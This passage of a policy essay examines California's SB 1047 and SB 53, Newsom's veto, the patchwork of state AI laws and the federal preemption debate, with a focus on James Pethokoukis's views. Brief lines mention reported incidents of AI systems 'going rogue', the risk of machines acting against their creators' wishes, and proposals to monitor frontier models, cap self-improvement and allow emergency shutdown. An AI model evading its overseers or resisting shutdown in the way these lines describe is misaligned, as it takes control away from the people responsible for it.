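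The perjury rule had caused much of the alarm about the bill. The R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* claimed that a developer could face criminal penalties if someone else misused its model. But perjury means lying under oath, and a developer would not have committed it just because a user committed a crime. Brookings listed the claim that the bill would send founders to jail as one of several misrepresentations of it.

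### Pethokoukis on SB 1047

Pethokoukis appears to have said nothing in public about SB 1047 by name. The closest he came was in a May 2024 interview with Adam Thierer, just after Colorado had passed an AI law. Thierer told him there was "a bigger and badder bill pending right now in California", almost certainly meaning SB 1047. Pethokoukis gave no opinion of the bill and asked whether Thierer wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states. His spring 2024 essay on AI rules doesn't mention the bill either. In October 2024, AEI published a post welcoming the veto, but that isn't evidence of Pethokoukis's view.

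In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, published in March 2025, Pethokoukis (2025) discusses a paper by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner. They calculate that if people are as averse to risk as research suggests, they should accept less than a one in 100,000 chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Pethokoukis objects that the result depends on assumptions nobody can prove, and that Growiec and Prettner are too dismissive of other dangers, such as pandemics, that AI might reduce. Still, he thinks a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be justified, and recommends that people "proceed carefully, adjust as needed, and learn continuously". He does not discuss whether the law should require developers to test their models.

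### The objections and the text

Some critics said the bill should have regulated misuse of the technology rather than the technology itself. AEI's *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer* (2024) attributes this position to Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, and likens the liability rules to punishing car makers for road accidents. Courts do hold car makers liable when the brakes fail, and a laboratory that skipped its safety tests would be in a similar position. But courts don't usually hold a car maker liable when a bank robber escapes in one of its cars, whereas SB 1047 could have made a developer liable for a stranger's deliberate crime if it had not taken reasonable care to prevent it. That duty was unusual, though the bill limited it to catastrophes.

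This objection does not follow easily from Pethokoukis's premise that regulators cannot foresee how people will use AI. Lawmakers who regulate misuse have to list the uses that matter, and Bronwyn Howell told Pethokoukis that the EU's list was poor. For SB 1047, lawmakers had to predict only which disasters would be worth preventing.

A second complaint was that the bill would hurt start-ups and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the February version would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". After the later amendments, From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who said the bill would still harm open-source development because it made developers liable for what others did with their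 models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised similar worries. In a reply to Li, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, called the bill a "light touch and measured first step" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2024).

The thresholds address most of the complaint about start-ups. A company that spent less than $100 million training its own model, or less than $10 million adapting someone else's, had none of the developer's duties. The bill's shutdown requirement also covered only copies the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to disable copies that others had already downloaded.

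Open-weight developers had more reason to worry. A company can block dangerous uses of a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The bill made developers consider what others might do to a model after release, so they might have been allowed to offer a model through a website but not to publish its weights. The medical-billing firm in the table would have had no duties but could have lost the free model it built on. This somewhat supports Goldman's prediction of consolidation, although small firms would suffer from losing free models, not from the compliance costs he had in mind.

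The objection closest to Pethokoukis's argument is that the bill addressed hypothetical harms. Lofgren said there was "little evidentiary basis" for it, and the AEI post, like Furman, pointed to lives that could be lost if AI advanced more slowly. The bill's findings say only that future AI "may" have the potential to help create such threats. In his 2025 essay Pethokoukis also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that AI is not alive, has no goals and so will not decide to kill anyone. That doesn't answer the bill's main concern, since people with harmful goals could use AI to build weapons or attack power grids. The danger of cyberattacks had become less hypothetical by 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the White House.

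The bill was less clearly precautionary in the strong sense than its critics suggested. It did not require officials to approve a model or developers to prove one safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the bill in his newsletter, thezvi, summarised most of its safeguards as requirements to have a policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. Ball disagreed, calling the bill sweeping in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* because it also set up an auditing industry with its own regulator and made data centres check their customers' identities. He said that only the liability rules had received much public debate.

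The evidence objection is strongest against the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, since a developer could lose a valuable product because of a forecast. It is much weaker against the duty to test, because anyone who wants to find out whether the harm is hypothetical has to test for it.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill only partly match a case against precaution. According to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was objecting that the bill regulated too little. The bill's text partly supports him, since the agency could not have extended it to a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

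He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and he wanted a future bill to cover only AI used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data (Fortune, 2024). His position is close to the EU's approach, which Pethokoukis and his guests criticise. It also misses the purpose of SB 1047. A model that mostly writes emails may still be able to help someone build a weapon, and the bill's tests dealt with that risk.

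Newsom's demand for evidence is closer to Pethokoukis's view. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill* quotes Newsom rejecting any solution not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. But the same veto message called for "proactive guardrails", and in a passage reproduced by Strange Loop Canon, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He therefore accepted the weak form of precaution, though not the version in SB 1047. He also had an economic interest to protect, and pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California.

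### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend an approach. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the law's main parts: published safety frameworks and transparency reports, a system for reporting critical safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster. MultiState (2025) adds that only large developers, with revenue of at least $500 million, must write the detailed frameworks, and that the law addresses catastrophes that injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage.

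SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or annual outside audits, and it does not forbid releasing a risky model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with $20 million for the laboratory's first serious violation under SB 1047. Wiener's California State Senate announcement says the law turns voluntary commitments by companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI into legal duties, so the extra cost to them should be small. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the law but would have preferred a federal one. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised the law from a libertarian position because it leaves room to experiment while giving the state information about risks as they emerge. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, also value the evidence its disclosures will produce.

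Ball, who had attacked SB 1047, supported SB 53. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, says Ball had been impressed by the new abilities of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. Ball still thinks premature regulation could lock in the wrong tools, and would prefer to regulate companies rather than models above a computing threshold. His change of mind is a good example of waiting for evidence and then acting on it, but the evidence was of what models could do, and advocates of permissionless innovation would normally wait for harm. SB 53 was also much milder than SB 1047, so his support for it doesn't mean the new models would have persuaded him to support the earlier bill.

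Pethokoukis does not appear to have commented on SB 53. In 2026 he interviewed Ball for *The Age of AI, an update* in Faster, Please!, which included a segment on holding AI companies accountable through audits. He said that year that he preferred a "report card" to a permission slip. SB 53 resembles a report card, but he was writing about the federal government and may object to a state issuing one.

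California has since moved back towards the bill it rejected. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that Newsom, facing alarm over incidents of AI systems going rogue, had revived parts of SB 1047 by executive order. Two months later, according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026), he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on AI systems improving themselves. He also wants the state to have emergency authority to shut AI down, whereas SB 1047 would have left shutdowns to the company. Supporters of early guardrails had told Pethokoukis that modest rules could prevent a harsher backlash later. California's experience fits that prediction but is weak evidence for it, because the same incidents might have led to the same proposals even if Newsom had signed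 SB 1047.

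## The patchwork of state laws and federal preemption

California is one of many states with AI laws, and a company that sells AI nationwide must obey all of them. When their requirements differ, opponents call the result a patchwork. A patchwork can raise companies' costs by duplicating work and can let the strictest large state set the rule for the whole country.

The duplication arises because each state defines AI in its own way and adds its own disclosures, impact assessments, reports and audits. The International Center for Law & Economics criticizes this in *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*. Suppose the first state's law costs a company $100,000 to obey, and four-fifths of that work also satisfies each later state. Fifty such laws would cost $1.08 million, compared with $5 million if none of the work carried over and $100,000 if every state accepted the same paperwork.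 A large company could easily afford any of these sums, but a start-up might abandon its product.

Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* explains that a company facing different state rules must either build the most restrictive set into every product or sell different versions in different states. If running two versions costs more than applying the strict rule everywhere, customers in Texas get the version designed for California. The company can leave a small state whose rules cost more than its sales there are worth, but it can rarely afford to leave California or New York. In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that the predicted chaos had not appeared and that no outlier state was setting national policy.

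### One company under two laws

A company that trains a frontier model and sells employers a tool built on it for ranking job applicants would have to deal with both Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. The Trump administration has singled out both as examples of bad state laws.

| | Colorado AI Act | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the business covered | The hiring tool | The frontier model |
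| Harm addressed | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Catastrophes |
| Main duties | The company takes reasonable care against discrimination and documents the tool; employers assess its effects, notify applicants and offer appeals | The company publishes a safety framework and reports serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Status | A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, and lawmakers moved to replace the law | The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

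The two laws don't contradict each other. The company has two sets of duties mainly because it is in two businesses. The RAISE Act overlaps much more with California's SB 53, which usually allows 15 days to report an incident. A developer can satisfy both by reporting to both states within 72 hours. New York's deadline would then in effect apply in California too, and the developer would have a little extra work filing a second form.

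A start-up that sold only the hiring tool would have more to fear. New York City already requires an independent bias audit of such tools, Colorado's law requires an impact assessment, and other states could each impose a different requirement. Colorado's definitions are also strange. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), by a colleague of Pethokoukis, quotes the complaint that calculators and spellcheckers do not count as AI under the law unless they become a substantial factor in an important decision.

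Colorado postponed its AI law before it took effect. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and that the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung, writing in June, expected Governor Jared Polis to sign.

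### Pethokoukis and Thierer

Pethokoukis interviewed Adam Thierer in May 2024, days after Polis signed the Colorado law. Thierer made nearly all the arguments about the states. He said 738 AI bills were pending in the United States, about 111 of them in Congress, which leaves about 627 in the states. The count excluded city proposals. New York alone had 80 bills, and he thought "any half of them would be a disaster."

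Thierer saw this as a reversal of the 1990s, when Congress and the Clinton administration set a national policy for online commerce. He wanted a moratorium that would give Congress a "learning period", and cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and a later law on commercial space travel.

Two of these precedents are weaker than he suggests. The 1998 act barred certain taxes but left states free to apply most of their other laws to internet companies. The space law restricted a federal agency's power to regulate passenger safety and had little effect on state authority. Congress also eventually made the three-year tax moratorium permanent and has repeatedly extended the pause on spaceflight safety rules.

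Pethokoukis asked Thierer, "So you want Congress to take this away from the states?" Thierer said he did, but that it would be "really, really hard", and that none of the 111 federal bills dealt with state regulation. Pethokoukis did not say whether he agreed, and then asked what the federal bills would do.

The patchwork is smaller than counts of pending bills suggest. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that governors had signed 219 of more than 1,000 state bills in 2025, and it cited Dean Ball's judgement that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. States that Trump won in 2024 passed 62 percent of the 219, so the laws do not come only from Democratic states. Using a different count, Reason (2025) reported about 100 measures in 38 states.

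The White House AI adviser David Sacks cited 1,200 bills in 2026 as evidence that the fifty states were regulating AI in fifty different ways. *Patchwork or Consensus*, a reply from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, argues that such claims do not match the laws states have actually passed. Even a few dozen serious laws could burden a small company if they set different rules for the same product.

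Pethokoukis (2025) came closest to a position on federal preemption in *Trump’s New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, a July 23 review of the White House's AI Action Plan. He wrote that "US states pursue their own regulatory hobbyhorses" while the White House was thinking about national advantage. He wanted policy to be "Proactionary rather than precautionary", with government dealing with real harms as they emerge. He did not say that Congress should override the states, although the Senate had rejected a proposal to do so three weeks earlier. He also did not mention the plan's recommendation to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules.

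His main criticism was that the plan did not address superintelligence. He described the chance of machines acting against their creators' wishes as "Likely not zero", and cited proposals for overseeing data centres and monitoring frontier models as examples of what a fuller policy might contain. He therefore wanted Washington to consider some forms of oversight, although he mocked the states for theirs.

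### A moratorium with no federal rules

The proposal the Senate had rejected was similar to Thierer's idea. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) explains that it would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically target AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Ordinary laws on fraud, privacy and consumer protection would still have applied. R Street classes this as express preemption, meaning that Congress explicitly displaces state law.

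The House passed the ten-year version in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. During the Senate dispute, LawAI reports, supporters cut it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to federal broadband funds. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. LawAI objected that the provision would have wiped out nearly all targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing."

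The AEI colleague who gave the moratorium two cheers had expected something to replace it eventually. He thought Congress could avoid hard decisions by pointing to state activity, so stopping states from regulating AI would put pressure on it to act. He preferred a five-year moratorium to a ten-year one. He also cited the 19 state privacy laws and a senior executive at a large technology company who was not sure the company could ever be "technically compliant" with them.

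His prediction about pressure could easily be wrong. Companies are among the strongest advocates of a national law because they want relief from state laws. If they got that relief for five years without a national law, they would have less reason to support one, and Congress would lose something it could offer them in exchange. Polis, who supported the moratorium despite having signed Colorado's law, is a better source on the burdens of a patchwork. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, given to a House committee in September 2025, quotes the governor's warning that the law would create "a complex compliance regime."

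A week after the vote, AEI published a quite different argument by another colleague, who usually defends decentralised government. This colleague doubted that either the states or Congress should regulate AI as such, because nobody "actually knows what they are trying to regulate." AEI therefore published at least two positions on preemption that summer, but neither can be assumed to be Pethokoukis's. He does not appear to have published a view of the moratorium.

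Republican leaders tried again late in 2025, this time seeking to include preemption in the annual defence bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill was not the best place for it. Reason judged that a separate bill could not get the 60 votes it would need in the Senate because the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley were opposed.

### Action by the president alone

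Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order to preempt state AI laws (Arroyo 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*), though that aim goes further than the order's legal force allows. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*, the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of objectionable ones. It also put some federal funding at risk for states that kept such laws.

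None of this cancels a state law. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (VanDruff and Gorecki, 2025) made this point within days. A president can direct federal officials, but preemption has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or an agency rule authorized by Congress. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is slightly too broad, since agencies do override state law in areas Congress has assigned to them, though Congress has not assigned AI in general to any agency.

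The order has still had some effect. Jung counts the Colorado case as the task force's first win, but Colorado agreed to pause a law that its own governor disliked, so the case offers little evidence of what would happen if a state fought back. The threat did not deter legislators elsewhere. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found states increasingly regulating AI. The next president could also withdraw the order in a day, so a company could not safely plan a product around it.

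### Preemption with a federal standard

After the moratorium failed, the debate settled on the position that there should be no preemption without a national framework. Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) calls this a "deviously simple consensus." It was simple because it left open what the framework would contain.

On March 20, 2026, the White House responded to the patchwork of state laws with recommendations to Congress. The seventh, quoted by the Free State Foundation (2026), is that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Kraus (2026) reported in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that House Speaker Mike Johnson supported the recommendations. They have no legal force, and CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national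 AI legislation* describes them as a call for Congress to act.

Pethokoukis mentioned the principles in the Faster, Please! post introducing his podcast with Ball that month. He quoted Ball, who called them "an excellent foundation" for legislation and said he would be happy to see them become law if Congress translated them well. Pethokoukis did not give his own opinion of the principles there.

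In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would put existing federal programmes into law and preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The preemption covers laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would therefore probably affect the RAISE Act and SB 53 more than rules about how an employer uses a hiring tool, and the start-up that sells such tools would get the least help.

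Critics said the draft offered too little in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, opposes a preemption period of any length. His *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* proposes a federal floor on matters such as existential safety and national security, with states free to go further. A floor would guarantee everyone minimum protection but would not end the patchwork, because companies would still have to check every state for stricter rules.

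Congress passed nothing before the elections. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only plausible measure was a weak one on electricity costs. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed a framework for frontier models. The AEI article blames her for blocking national privacy rules that would have superseded California's. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute replied to her framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal law could help only if it was a single, preemptive statute.

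Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now but thinks it could lead to a federal standard. The new Congress wants heavier regulation than the president does. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that its bills must survive his veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

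Democrats could offer to support preemption of state AI laws in exchange for federal safety rules that Trump would sign. But they may prefer to wait, because the state laws they like stay in force in the meantime.

### The case for the states

Many state legislators say they are acting because Congress won't. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a state senator wrote in 2025 that Congress had done "almost nothing" about public concern over AI and was now trying to stop the states from acting. The record since then supports the first half of that complaint, though that doesn't make every state law a good one. In 2026 there was still no federal AI law for a person harmed by a biased hiring tool to rely on.

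In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier add that other industries already cope with different rules in different states. Insurance is an obvious example, since states are insurers' main regulators, but cars are a more instructive one. For decades the Clean Air Act let California set its own exhaust standards and let other states copy them, but no state could create a third set. Carmakers coped partly because Congress had limited the variety. A similar rule for AI would keep some state authority and remove most of the duplication, though it would give California even more influence.

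Sanders and Schneier also argue that states can test different approaches. This should appeal to anyone who thinks, as Pethokoukis does, that regulators know too little to write good rules, because a mistake in one state does less damage than a national one. The Cato Institute (2025) disagrees and warns that state experiments can "bubble over" in an interconnected economy and disrupt activity elsewhere.

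These two arguments can't both be fully right. If companies apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, nobody can compare regulated customers with unregulated ones, so the experiment produces little evidence. That comparison is possible if companies adapt their products state by state, but then the strictest state isn't setting the rule for the country. Colorado has produced hardly any evidence for either argument, because the state delayed its law and then a court blocked it, though the attempt did show how difficult such a law is to draft.

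The most direct argument against state AI laws is that AI services cross state borders. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues that nothing naturally confines data to one state, so virtually all economic activity involving AI is interstate commerce. This gives Congress the power to preempt state laws, but does not by itself forbid states to act. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farms in other states.

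The argument for federal preemption is strongest for laws on developing frontier models. A company trains such a model once for the whole world, so a New York rule about training affects people who can't vote there. The argument is much weaker when a Denver landlord uses software to reject a Denver tenant. That decision is local even if the server is in Oregon, and Colorado has regulated decisions like it for generations.

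### What slow lawmaking costs

In the conversation where he asked Thierer about the states, Pethokoukis also welcomed Congress's inability to pass laws because it gave the technology a chance to develop. But only Congress can enact lasting preemption. Over two and a half years of delay, the states have passed more laws and Congress has set no national standard. Thierer was also glad that Congress was too dysfunctional to pursue its bad ideas, but a few minutes later he saw the drawback, calling the states "the biggest problem" and saying that Congress would probably not stop them.

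Pethokoukis's premise that governments seldom repeal bad rules makes this problem worse for him, because each year of federal inaction would let more of those rules become permanent. Colorado's retreat suggests that states can sometimes correct themselves, at least before a law takes effect. That would make federal delay less harmful, but it would also weaken his general case against regulating early.

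Congress could preempt state laws quickly while moving slowly on federal rules. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws took this approach, and the Senate rejected it 99–1. Since then, supporters of preemption have had to offer a federal standard in return, so anyone who wants the states out of AI development has to say which federal rules they would accept. The public "report card" that Pethokoukis favoured in 2026 might be one such rule, though he has not proposed that exchange himself. A Congress controlled by Democrats might want much more regulation in return.
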